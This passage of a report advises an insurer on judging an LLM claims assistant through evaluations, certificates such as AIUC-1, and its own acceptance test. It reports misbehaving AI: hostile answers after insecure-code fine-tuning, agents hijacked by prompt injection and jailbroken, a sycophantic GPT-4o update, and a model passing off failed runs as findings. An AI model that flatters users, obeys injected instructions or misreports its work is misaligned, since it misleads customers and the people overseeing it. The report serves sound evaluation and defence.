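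The vendor may also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as an insurer's past conversations. Research in 2023 showed that fine-tuning on even harmless examples could make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security flaws without mentioning them. On a selected set of open questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, for example that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o and a version fine-tuned on secure code never did so. A vendor is unlikely to train an assistant on such bad examples, but the experiment shows that narrow training can change behaviour far outside the task. The vendor should therefore repeat its safety tests after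 fine-tuning, even if the assistant's answers about claims have improved.

Compression stores a model's weights with less precision so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (Mekala and colleagues, 2025) compared five open-weight models before and after compression on 9,700 test examples. Storing each weight in 8 bits reduced accuracy by about 0.8% on average. With 4 bits the losses were much larger, up to 59% on some tasks with long inputs, and they tended to be worse in languages other than English. The loss also depended on the model and the compression method. Under the same 4-bit method, one large model lost little accuracy while another lost 32% on the same task. An insurer whose policy wordings run to 80 pages should ask whether the model is compressed and, if so, how the vendor tested it on long documents.

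Output quality varies by language even without compression, and Anthropic acknowledges this variation in the Fable 5.1 card. English results are therefore a poor guide to how well an assistant will serve customers in Hungarian.

The final change is in who uses the model. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean et al., 2025) tested three models and 1,298 people in the UK on ten medical scenarios. On their own, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models identified one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group that used whatever sources it liked. Participants often left out important details or failed to pick the right suggestion from several. Policyholders with a flooded kitchen may do the same. The assistant will often receive messages like "water everywhere, am I covered", whereas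 a developer's benchmark usually gives the model a complete, carefully written question.

### Outside researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies have recently let outsiders examine more of their work. External testers used to see mainly the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the most severe risks may arise while a developer is still using a model internally. It also argues that this is too narrow, because many risks depend as much on the controls around the model as on the model itself. Apollo has an interest in the argument, since it sells evaluations and wanted to become an embedded evaluator.

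On 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests leading models. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require METR to remove certain kinds of confidential information.

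Those removals can be extensive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examines how far AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and to describe important evidence it had to leave out, so readers can see where they must rely on METR's judgement without being able to check it.

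OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine their developer's controls (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce will spend six weeks assessing how well OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and similar behaviour (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the other two agreements. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward. Goodfire will analyse the internals of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, an arrangement Mowshowitz considers close to contract work.

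OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but critics say the programme falls well short of that. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (NPR, 2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that the scopes are very narrow, only two of the assessors seem free to talk to staff, and none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI responded that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

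If METR or Apollo confirms a developer's claims about its monitoring or training, the insurer has more reason to believe them. If Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests miss deceptive behaviour, the insurer should give less weight to good results from the same tests in a system card. But OpenAI's first assessments cover models during training and internal use, and METR's November report covers research inside Anthropic. None of this work covers a claims assistant or its vendor. A vendor may therefore be truthful in advertising a model "independently assessed by METR" even though METR has not tested the vendor's product.

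### Open-weight models

A vendor that downloads a model's weights may have no contract with the developer. Nobody has to warn the vendor of a newly found weakness, and the developer can't repair a copy it doesn't host. The vendor also has to supply any filters the developer would have run on its own service. But anyone can test the model, so public evidence about it can come from people the developer did not choose.

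Governments have produced some of that evidence. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones in its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025). It tested for agent hijacking, which is prompt injection aimed at AI agents. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model at the time, were on average 12 times as likely to follow the injected instructions as agents built on the leading American models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details. When testers used a common technique for getting around a model's refusals, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

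The insurer's assistant reads repair invoices from strangers, so the hijacking result gives the insurer a strong reason to test for hidden instructions if its vendor uses R1-0528. The result doesn't give a failure rate for the assistant, because the vendor may have added filters and restricted the assistant's tools. The government also had a stake in the comparison, since it wants American models to win customers abroad. One of the American models was open-weight, so publishing weights can't by itself explain the gap. The figures are weak evidence about the newer models DeepSeek has since released, or about models from other Chinese firms.

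On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies that adopt Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customise and effective. The Record (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, reports that the report's examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs call the trend a security risk, warn that removing the models later would take years, and recommend barring them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

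The companies' choices suggest that the models perform well enough for commercial products, and the chairs' concerns are mainly about security and dependence. Neither shows whether a particular product is safe. The recommendations are not law, but if they became law, a vendor that also sells to the US government might have to change models, and earlier test results would no longer apply to its product. Buyers therefore have a reason to ask which model a product uses and who trained it, which the vendor's brand name may not reveal.

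### The vendor's own tests

The vendor is the first firm that can test the whole product. A careful vendor compares several models on the same tasks before choosing one. It then keeps a regression suite, a fixed set of tests that it repeats after every change to check whether anything that used to work has broken. Finally, staff use the product themselves and decide whether it is ready.

*How we evaluate AI models and LLMs for GitHub Copilot* (2025) describes this process for Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, which runs on models from several developers. GitHub uses more than 4,000 automated tests. For some of these tests, engineers break about 100 working software projects so that each fails its own checks, then measure how often a candidate model can repair them. To test Copilot's chat function, GitHub asks more than 1,000 technical questions and uses an LLM judge, a language model that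 grades the answers. People regularly audit the judge's grades. GitHub also switches some of its own employees to a new model before customers get it, and repeats its tests every day on the models already in use.

A vendor of insurance software could copy most of this, but grading would be harder. A repaired program either passes its checks or fails them, but someone who knows the policy has to judge whether an answer about storm damage is complete. The *AlphaEval* survey also found that many vendors have far less evidence to show.

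Even a large test suite will miss a fault that nobody thought to test for. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model excessively flattering and prone to endorse users' doubts and impulses. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the automated tests had looked good and that users in a small trial had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. It began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI missed the fault even though it was testing its own model in its own product and had far more staff than most vendors have. This is a good reason to ask a vendor what its reviewers objected to, as well as how the product scored.

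Choosing a model by its test score also tends to inflate the score the vendor reports. Suppose a vendor tries five models on 200 questions, and each model would answer 90% of all such questions correctly. Chance alone will typically move each score by about two percentage points. If the five sets of errors are independent, the best score will average about 92.5%. The vendor then chooses that model and reports its score, although the model will do no better than the others on new questions. The bias grows if the vendor keeps adjusting the system prompt until the model answers the same 200 questions correctly.

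*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) documents this kind of selection among developers. Before releasing its Llama 4 models, Meta privately tested 27 versions on Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks models by users' votes. The site's rules allowed developers to withhold weaker results, so readers could not tell how many versions a developer had tested to get a high rank.

Developers also select the customer quotations in their launch announcements. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra includes praise from the maker of Devin, a coding agent, for the model's "state-of-the-art performance" on its internal testing benchmark. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it also published comments from customers who had run their own tests with early access. These customers tested the models inside real products, which makes their experience more relevant than most benchmarks, but readers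 cannot inspect the tests.

The insurer should therefore ask the vendor for the material behind its headline score:

- the test questions, or a random sample of them, with an explanation of where they came from
- the model snapshot, system prompt version and settings used in each run
- the results for every model and version the vendor tried, including those it rejected
- full transcripts of the failures, and what the vendor changed in response
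- the grading instructions, and how often an LLM judge disagreed with a qualified person
- any objections from reviewers, and the reason the vendor released the product despite them.

A vendor may have good reasons to keep its test questions private, such as preventing competitors from copying them. The insurer can offer to view them under a confidentiality agreement. It can also bring 50 questions from its own call centre and watch the vendor run them. If a product that scored 95% on the vendor's questions answers only 40 of the 50 correctly, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Either the vendor's questions were easier than those policyholders ask, or the vendor had tuned the product to its own questions.

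## Certificates, audit reports and vendor questionnaires

A vendor that refuses to share its test transcripts may still send the insurer a folder of certificates, audit reports and completed questionnaires. Most of these describe how the vendor runs its business, but the insurer also needs to know what the assistant will tell a policyholder. The four kinds of document it is most likely to receive cover different things:

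| Document | Who examines the vendor | What it attests | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 report | An accountancy firm | The vendor's controls over security and any other areas the vendor adds | Whether the assistant answers correctly or resists manipulation |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A certification body, normally with accreditation from a national authority | The vendor's system for managing its AI work | How any particular product behaves |
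| AIUC-1 certificate | An auditor for the controls, and AIUC for the technical tests | Safeguards and test results for a named AI agent | Tools, documents and settings outside the scope of the audit |
| Questionnaire | Usually nobody, because the vendor answers for itself | What the vendor says it does | Whether the answers are true |

### SOC 2, ISO/IEC 42001 and questionnaires

A SOC 2 report contains an accountancy firm's opinion on a service provider's controls. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the criteria. Every report covers security, and the vendor can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. A Type 1 report assesses whether the controls were well designed on a given date. A Type 2 report also tests whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months.

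The insurer could learn from a Type 2 report that the vendor promptly closes the accounts of staff who leave, but not whether the assistant confuses storm damage with flood damage. Attacks specific to AI agents, such as prompt injection, are also outside the report's scope, as the cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. The criteria may soon address some of these gaps. KPMG, which carries out SOC 2 examinations, expects forthcoming changes to cover emerging technologies such as AI.

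A vendor may exclude its subcontractors' controls from a SOC 2 report as long as it discloses the exclusion, so a report on the claims assistant may not cover the model developer at all. The report also lists controls that the customer must operate, such as deciding which of its own staff can see conversation logs. If the insurer doesn't operate these controls, it can't rely on the auditor's opinion for its own use of the product.

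ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews an organisation uses to manage its AI work. A certified vendor has a process for setting and reviewing quality targets, but its product may still miss them.

The standard's strength is that outsiders check the certifiers. BSI, the British standards body, is accredited for this work by authorities in the United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands (BSI, 2026). A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets competence rules for the auditors. BSI says the companion standard is a response to a shortage of qualified people and to doubts about independence, since AI developers provide many of the UK's assurance services.

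Questionnaires can go into more detail than either document. Many buyers base theirs on a published catalogue of controls, such as the AI Controls Matrix from the nonprofit Cloud Security Alliance. The alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) cover firms that train and distribute models, while its *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* cover firms in the vendor's position. This division helps the insurer avoid asking the vendor questions that only the developer can answer. However, many of the controls concern procedure. The first one for application providers is about having audit policies and reviewing them at least once a year.

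A questionnaire's weakness is that the vendor assesses itself. Risk Ledger, a platform for supplier questionnaires, asks whether a firm evaluates the effects of changes to its underlying AI model, including a model from an outside source. It then asks the firm to describe its method or upload documents. A vendor can answer yes whether it reruns thousands of tests after each update or has an engineer try a few prompts. The insurer should therefore give a yes little weight and ask for the results of the vendor's latest evaluation.

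### What AIUC-1 requires

AIUC-1 comes closer to the insurer's question because it applies to a particular AI agent and includes technical tests. It comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that emerged in July 2025 with $15 million from investors and a plan to combine insurance, audits and certification for AI agents, according to Fortune (2025). In July 2026 AIUC attached the standard's requirements and controls to its *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. That release has 51 requirements in force, in six domains:

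| Domain | Requirements | Examples relevant to the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keeping business customers' data apart; preventing leaks of personal data |
| Security | 10 | Outside attack tests; preventing actions the agent has no authority to take |
| Safety | 12 | Internal tests before release; outside tests for harmful or off-topic answers |
| Reliability | 4 | Safeguards against invented answers and misuse of tools, with outside tests of both |
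| Accountability | 15 | Incident plans, activity logs, approval of changes, checks on the model developer |
| Society | 2 | Safeguards against use for cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction |

External auditors accredited by AIUC check the vendor's policies, settings and records. AIUC runs the technical tests, reviews the auditor's material and issues the certificate. Schellman (2026), a US audit firm, became the first accredited auditor in February 2026. BSI also offers the audit (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*). The accountancy firm Sensiba (2026) announced its full accreditation in November.

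Six of the 51 requirements call for tests by outsiders. The tests cover harmful answers, off-topic answers, invented answers, tool use, resistance to attack, and any other risks the vendor has defined for the product. The vendor must have each test repeated at least every three months. For the other 45 requirements, an auditor mostly looks for evidence that a safeguard or document exists.

A certificate lasts 12 months if the vendor keeps passing the quarterly tests, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026). Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, adds that AIUC has published no procedure for handling a vendor that fails a test. The insurer therefore can't assume that AIUC would quickly withdraw the certificate after a failed test, or that anyone would tell the vendor's customers.

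None of the 51 requirements or their controls sets a maximum failure rate. For example, a vendor must have outsiders evaluate invented answers, but the text doesn't specify how many are too many. There may be a pass mark elsewhere, since Zeno.FM's summary of a podcast with AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani, *AIUC-1*, describes the result as a pass or fail on thousands of simulated attacks.

The insurer should ask for the pass mark and the number of failures. According to Mindgard, the automated tests use more than 5,000 scenarios, many of them variants of the same attack. If the pass mark were 99%, an agent could fail 50 of them and still pass. The insurer would want to know whether all 50 failures involved opening another customer's file.

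Two certified products may also have met different requirements. AIUC decides which requirements apply based on what the agent can do and where it operates. At least five are optional, including flagging high-risk answers for human review and letting users stop or redirect the agent. The insurer may consider both of these essential for an assistant that answers distressed homeowners.

Some of the evidence behind a certificate comes from the model developer. For both requirements in the Society domain, the main recommended evidence is the developer's results from testing the model for dangerous capabilities. Under a requirement on copyright, the developer's legal protections may serve as the main safeguard. In these areas, the certificate shows that the vendor collected the developer's documents, many of which the insurer could have read itself.

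### When the underlying model changes

Two AIUC-1 requirements apply directly when a vendor switches models. First, the vendor must decide in advance which changes need formal approval and name the person who approves each one. AIUC recommends requiring approval for choosing a model, significantly editing the system prompt, adding or removing filters, and other changes with a material effect, such as one that moves test scores by 10%. Second, the vendor must run its own tests before it releases such a change.

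Neither requirement includes an outside test before customers get the new model. If the vendor switched models the day after a quarterly test, the insurer's assistant could hold about 50,000 conversations before the next test.

AIUC took a stricter position in its recommendation to the Financial Stability Board, listing a new model, version or developer among the changes that should lead a financial institution to reassess the affected risks and controls. AIUC has separate rules on re-certification. The insurer should ask the vendor whether those rules require an outside retest after a model change, and how soon.

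### Certified products and the AICPA offering

Several well-known holders of the certificate rely heavily on other firms' models. They include Harvey, a legal assistant; Fin, a customer-service agent; Cursor, a coding tool; and Lovable, which builds apps from written instructions. Fin is the most similar to the insurer's assistant. Fin's product page *AIUC-1 Certification* says that such agents may read customer data, follow business policies and use tools as well as generate answers.

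Companies in accounting have adopted the AIUC-1 standard quickly. Fieldguide (2026) announced a certificate for its audit and advisory platform in May, and KPMG has one for its own AI capability. In November, the financial software company BlackLine said it was the first in its category to be certified (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*).

On 19 October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint certification. They call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes it as a combination of the existing SOC 2 and AIUC-1 reviews.

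A combined SOC 2 and AIUC-1 review should be convenient for buyers. Now, a vendor's SOC 2 report may cover its whole cloud service while its AIUC-1 certificate covers one agent, and the buyer has to work out where they overlap. The AICPA's involvement also gives AIUC-1 the backing of a long-established professional body. But a combined review doesn't by itself test the insurer's policy wordings, and AIUC has a commercial interest in it.

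### Objections to AIUC's choice of scope and its many roles

The first objection is that the vendor controls too much of the process. Zeltser notes that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one, which agent to certify and which tools and data to include. The vendor also chooses its auditor. Audit firms compete for repeat business, and a reputation for quick, easy audits may help them win it. SOC 2 has the same weakness. A careful buyer can read the scope and allow for its limits, but can't easily tell whether the auditor was lenient.

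AIUC's position is more unusual because it writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. The security researcher Zack Korman argues that this creates conflicts of interest at every step. Zeltser compares AIUC to credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. An interview summary, TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), reports that AIUC modelled its standard partly on the ratings of Moody's, one of those agencies.

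AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they lose money if certified agents cause losses. Rating agencies had no comparable stake in the bonds they rated. The first policy, sold in February 2026 to the voice AI company ElevenLabs, covers data leaks and financial losses from invented answers.

The reply is partly persuasive, but much depends on who pays the claims. Mindgard, citing media reports, writes that AIUC is not a licensed insurer. AIUC designs and prices the policies, while a partner insurer issues them and pays the claims. Beazley has been named as one partner. AIUC earns commission, part of which may depend on how profitable the policies are.

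Suppose a vendor pays a premium of €50,000, AIUC keeps €10,000 of it as commission, and a fault in the vendor's agent leads to a claim of €500,000. The partner pays the whole claim. AIUC might lose some later commission and, if such claims became common, the partnership. That gives it a reason to avoid disasters, but a much weaker one than if it paid the claim.

The partner has its own money at stake, so it has good reason to examine AIUC's tests. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers article, similarly argues that compulsory liability insurance would be a better way to regulate AI developers than letting them choose their auditors, because insurers would put their own capital behind their risk assessments. Applied to AIUC-1, the argument supports trusting the partner's judgement more than AIUC's, but only for agents that are insured. A vendor can hold the certificate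 without buying a policy.

Insurance also gives AIUC little reason to look for small harms. A policyholder who abandons a valid €300 claim after a wrong answer may never discover the mistake, so nobody will claim on the vendor's policy. The policyholder's insurer could have 2,000 such cases a year without AIUC or its partner losing anything.

Despite these objections, AIUC-1 has some value, because an outside test by a firm with mixed incentives is better evidence than a vendor's unsupported assurance. AIUC itself told the Financial Stability Board that certificates and system cards cannot show by themselves that a particular use is properly configured and controlled. It also disclosed its commercial interest and warned that relying on a few assurance firms could give many institutions the same false confidence.

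### Reading a certificate

Suppose that on 5 December 2026 the insurer receives an AIUC-1 certificate that is valid until March 2027. It should ask for the full audit report and the latest quarterly test results, then compare them with the product it intends to buy. In this invented case, it finds the following:

| Item | In the audit and test reports | In the insurer's product | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
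| Agent | The vendor's standard customer-service agent | The same agent with a system prompt for insurance claims | The findings on company policies still apply, but the answers may differ |
| Model version | A snapshot from February 2026 | A newer model, in use since October | No outside test covers the current model |
| Tools | Document search and transfer to a person | Also a lookup in the claims database | Nobody outside has tested whether the lookup can reveal a stranger's claim |
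| Data flows | Typed questions and help pages | Also repair invoices uploaded by customers | Nobody outside has tested for instructions hidden in invoices |
| Test date | Audit in March, last quarterly test on 8 September | Release planned for January | The next test is due by 8 December and could cover the new model |
| Exclusions | All languages except English | Customers write in English and Hungarian | There is no outside evidence about answers in Hungarian |

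The certificate is genuine and current, but it does not cover the parts of the assistant that worry the insurer most. It is still useful because an auditor has seen the vendor's incident plans, access rules and data policies, and outsiders have attacked an earlier version of the agent. The insurer can spend less time on those subjects.

The insurer can also ask the vendor to widen the December test. AIUC-1 already requires outside tests of tool use, so the vendor could add the claims lookup to them. The requirement to test for further risks is even more useful, because it covers any answers the vendor has defined as high-risk for its product. If the vendor adds "misstates what a policy covers" to that list, outsiders will have to test for it every quarter. If the vendor refuses, the insurer will at least know what it needs to test itself.

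Insurers can confirm some certificates in a public register. For example, the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun* (2025) shows an AIUC-1 certificate for a sales coaching product aimed partly at insurers. A listing protects the insurer against a forged or expired document, but it does not replace reading the scope in the audit report.

### Whether certified products fail less often

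There appears to be no published evidence that products with an AIUC-1 or ISO/IEC 42001 certificate fail less often than similar products without one. AIUC-1 may be too new for such evidence to exist. The standard dates from 2025, its first accredited auditor started in February 2026, and many certificates are only months old.

A fair comparison would also be difficult because vendors that seek certificates may already be more careful than others. Fieldguide, for instance, had an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a SOC 2 Type 2 report before it obtained AIUC-1. If its product failed less often than a rival's, the cause might be good engineering that predated all three. A researcher would need to measure the same products before and after certification, or compare vendors of similar size and experience on the same tasks.

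AIUC and its partners could eventually publish insurance claims data for certified agents. The data would help in assessing large losses, but it would miss most small errors and there would be no claims figures for uninsured products to compare it with. For now, the insurer has no basis for assuming that a certified product fails less often. It can use the test results behind the certificate if the vendor shares them.

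### The Carnegie Mellon assurance framework

In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University propose a broader kind of review that examines both how an organisation built an AI system and what the system produces. It is designed for outside professionals to use at any stage, from the first idea to monitoring after release. It is meant to find problems early and recommend improvements, whereas they associate audits with checking for compliance after the fact and assigning blame.

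The framework has four parts:

1. A responsibility matrix sets out who should be involved at each stage, and how. It covers leaders, designers, developers, deployers, users and the people the system affects.
2. An interview protocol gives the assessor questions for each group, to find out whether its members did their part.
3. A maturity matrix describes good practice at each stage, and the assessor uses it to rate both the process and its results.
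4. A report template presents the findings and recommended improvements in a standard form.

An assessor of the claims assistant might learn from the vendor's engineers that they tested the document search only on current policies, and from call-centre staff that many customers still hold older ones. Each group might have missed the problem on its own, and a certificate audit that looked only at the vendor's records could easily miss it too.

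The method assumes that the assessor can interview the people who built the system and examine its data, models and test results. This assumption is a serious problem for a product built on another firm's model. The vendor's staff can describe the application layer, but the model developer's staff have no reason to give interviews to one insurer's assessor. The assessor would have to leave the parts of the matrix about the model blank or fill them in from the system card.

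Kim and colleagues tried the framework on two real systems, one that tags business documents at a large private company and one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance. They report early evidence that the framework is usable in different organisations and identifies problems specific to each system. From the trials, they also found that assessors need flexibility and that the timing of a review matters.

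A trial this small can show that the method is workable and can find real problems, but not how many problems it misses or whether a simpler review would have found the same ones, a possibility the researchers acknowledge. The people who applied the framework had also designed it, so an ordinary auditor might find it harder to use. The six outside experts judged how useful the framework seemed without having applied it themselves. Even if all six had approved and had been a random sample of their profession, their approval would be consistent with about a third of the profession disapproving.

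The paper also does not try to prove that a better process leads to a better product. It treats this as a widely accepted premise and calls for larger, longer studies. ISO/IEC 42001 and most of AIUC-1 rest on the same premise. The premise is sensible, but a well-run vendor can still sell an assistant that gives the wrong deadline for a burst-pipe claim.

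## Designing the buyer's acceptance test

The insurer has to ask the assistant about burst-pipe claims repeatedly, in the words policyholders use, to learn whether it gives the right deadline. An acceptance test does this systematically. The insurer chooses the risks that matter, turns each into a measurable criterion, builds the test cases, decides how to grade the answers, runs the test and accepts or rejects the product. The insurer should settle the criteria before seeing any results, because people who already know a product scored 93% may persuade themselves that 90% was always enough.

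### Why a model's ranking is not enough

Evidence from the research group Epoch AI suggests that the insurer still needs to do this work when the assistant runs on one of the best models in the world, although a vendor may argue otherwise. Epoch AI publishes an index that combines models' scores on many benchmarks, and it also tests models on tasks its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research.

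In October 2026 Epoch gave six models 11 of these tasks (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements that Epoch sets for its employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026), although GPT-6 Astra ranked higher on the index. The next month, newer versions of the two models were almost level on the index, but on the tasks GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). None of the six models in that round met Epoch's standard on any task.

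With so few tasks, a different selection could shrink or reverse the gap, and the result doesn't show that Fable 5.2 would answer claims enquiries better. But a buyer relying on the index would have had no reason to expect any difference.

The errors also matter more than the average suggests. In one October task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Hong and colleagues point out that Epoch would have rejected or revised every output if an employee had submitted it. Epoch's staff can repair a flawed draft before anyone uses it, but a policyholder reading a chat window usually can't.

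### Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot

The most detailed public account of how organisations test such products comes from Singapore. In February 2025 the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, and its nonprofit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot with 17 organisations that had deployed or built a generative AI product and 16 specialist testing firms. The AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes products from banks, hospitals, an airport and an insurer, among others. Twelve products served employees and five served customers or the public. In 12 of the 17, a person routinely reviewed the output.

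The testers had to examine the whole application and could not come from the firm that had built or deployed it. Most used a few hundred test cases, though two used tens or hundreds of thousands. Many of the tests took the deployer and tester a combined 50 to 100 hours, spread over two to four weeks, and a few took hundreds of hours. The insurer could probably spare the time for a similar exercise, since 100 hours is less than two weeks' work for two people.

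IMDA and the Foundation did not ask to see the test results, so the pilot shows how firms test their products, but not how often the products failed or whether testing made them safer. Of the 17 products, 16 were already live, seven of them in a beta version or with a limited group of users. The insurer, by contrast, has no logs from real conversations to draw on, but it can still refuse the product.

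IMDA later turned the lessons into a voluntary guide, the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), after consulting more than 60 companies. It covers five risks: inaccurate answers, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leaks and vulnerability to adversarial prompts, which are inputs designed to override a product's safeguards. The consultation draft covered four risks, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, and IMDA added the risk of biased decisions afterwards.

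The pilot became a permanent scheme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in July 2025. The OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) explains that the scheme connects builders and deployers with testing firms for up to three months, and that each test leads to a published case study or report. The product must be live or intended for live use, and the test must teach the organisers something new, so they might turn away a routine chatbot. Participants do not receive regulatory approval. If the insurer applied, it would need to agree with the vendor in advance on what the case study could reveal.

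IMDA has also worked with Singapore Airlines and the testing firm Resaro on an assistant much like the insurer's, which searches documents to answer questions. Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* presents the test method as a reference for firms that test similar assistants.

### Choosing the risks

The deployers in the pilot began by naming the risks that mattered most to them. Fifteen of the 17 named inaccurate, incomplete or unstable output. Nine named breaches of the rules for their use, and nine named harmful content. Five named reputational damage, five named unfair bias, and only three each named security and improper disclosure of data.

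The insurer shouldn't copy that ranking, because most of the pilot's products were for employees, who have less reason than a fraudster to attack them. The claims assistant talks to strangers, reads the invoices they upload and can open claim records, so security and data leaks belong near the top of its list.

Participants narrowed their lists in two ways. Some, including Standard Chartered bank and its tester PwC, took a comprehensive catalogue of AI risks and rated each one's importance. Others, including Changi Airport, asked what mattered to the organisation and the people affected, and looked at regulatory frameworks later. The AI Verify Foundation found that starting from a catalogue gives more confidence about compliance, while starting from the organisation's own concerns is often faster but may require more work afterwards to justify the choices.

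The insurer can do both in a few meetings. Its call-centre staff and complaints team can list the mistakes that have cost policyholders money, and a compliance officer can then check the list against the Starter Kit's five risks. This could show that the list omits a risk such as bias. The assistant doesn't decide claims, but it might give fuller answers to people who write fluently. The insurer could test for this by sending the same question in polished and broken English and comparing the answers.

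### Setting criteria and thresholds

A risk such as "inaccuracy" is too vague to test. Two graders need to be able to read the same transcript and agree on whether the assistant failed, and the insurer needs to know how many failures are too many. Its criteria might look like this:

| Risk | Criterion | Highest acceptable rate | Unacceptable even once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong information | Every statement about cover, limits and deadlines agrees with the customer's own policy | 0.1% of conversations | Telling a customer that the insurer has approved a claim when it has not |
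| Incomplete answers | The answer includes every step and document the customer needs | 5% of conversations | Leaving out a deadline that is about to expire |
| Needless refusals | The assistant answers questions within its remit | 10% of those questions | Giving a customer who reports danger no way to reach a person |
| Data leaks | The answer contains personal data only about the customer who has logged in | None | Any detail of another customer's claim |
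| Hidden instructions | The assistant ignores instructions inside uploaded documents | 2% of attempted attacks | Opening a record or changing payment details on an attacker's instructions |

The needless-refusal criterion stops the vendor from passing the other tests with an assistant that hardly answers anything. Changi Airport used a similar measure, the share of refused requests that its chatbot should have answered.

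IMDA says that no single pass mark can suit every product, so the insurer has to justify its own. It can start by estimating what errors would cost. If each one cost €500 to put right, even a 0.1% rate of wrong information would cost €100,000 a year. The insurer can also measure how often its call-centre staff misstate cover. If they do so in 0.5% of calls, a limit of 0.1% is five times as strict as the standard it already accepts from people. The stricter limit may be justified, because one fault in the assistant can mislead every customer who asks the same question, but the insurer should choose it deliberately.

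A ready-made score can't replace these decisions. AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing*, a tutorial for the Foundation's free testing tool, Moonshot, shows how to run a data-disclosure test that ends in a grade from A to E. The insurer couldn't tell from an A alone whether the assistant had revealed even one customer's file.

A metric's definition can also mislead. Many testing tools offer a measure called faithfulness, which compares an answer with the documents the product searched. The AI Verify Foundation warns that it may measure whether the documents support the answer or only whether they don't contradict it. Suppose a policyholder asks whether the insurer will pay for a hotel, the search returns a passage about pipe repairs that doesn't mention hotels, and the assistant replies that the policy covers 14 nights. That answer would pass a test that looks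 only for contradictions but fail one that requires support.

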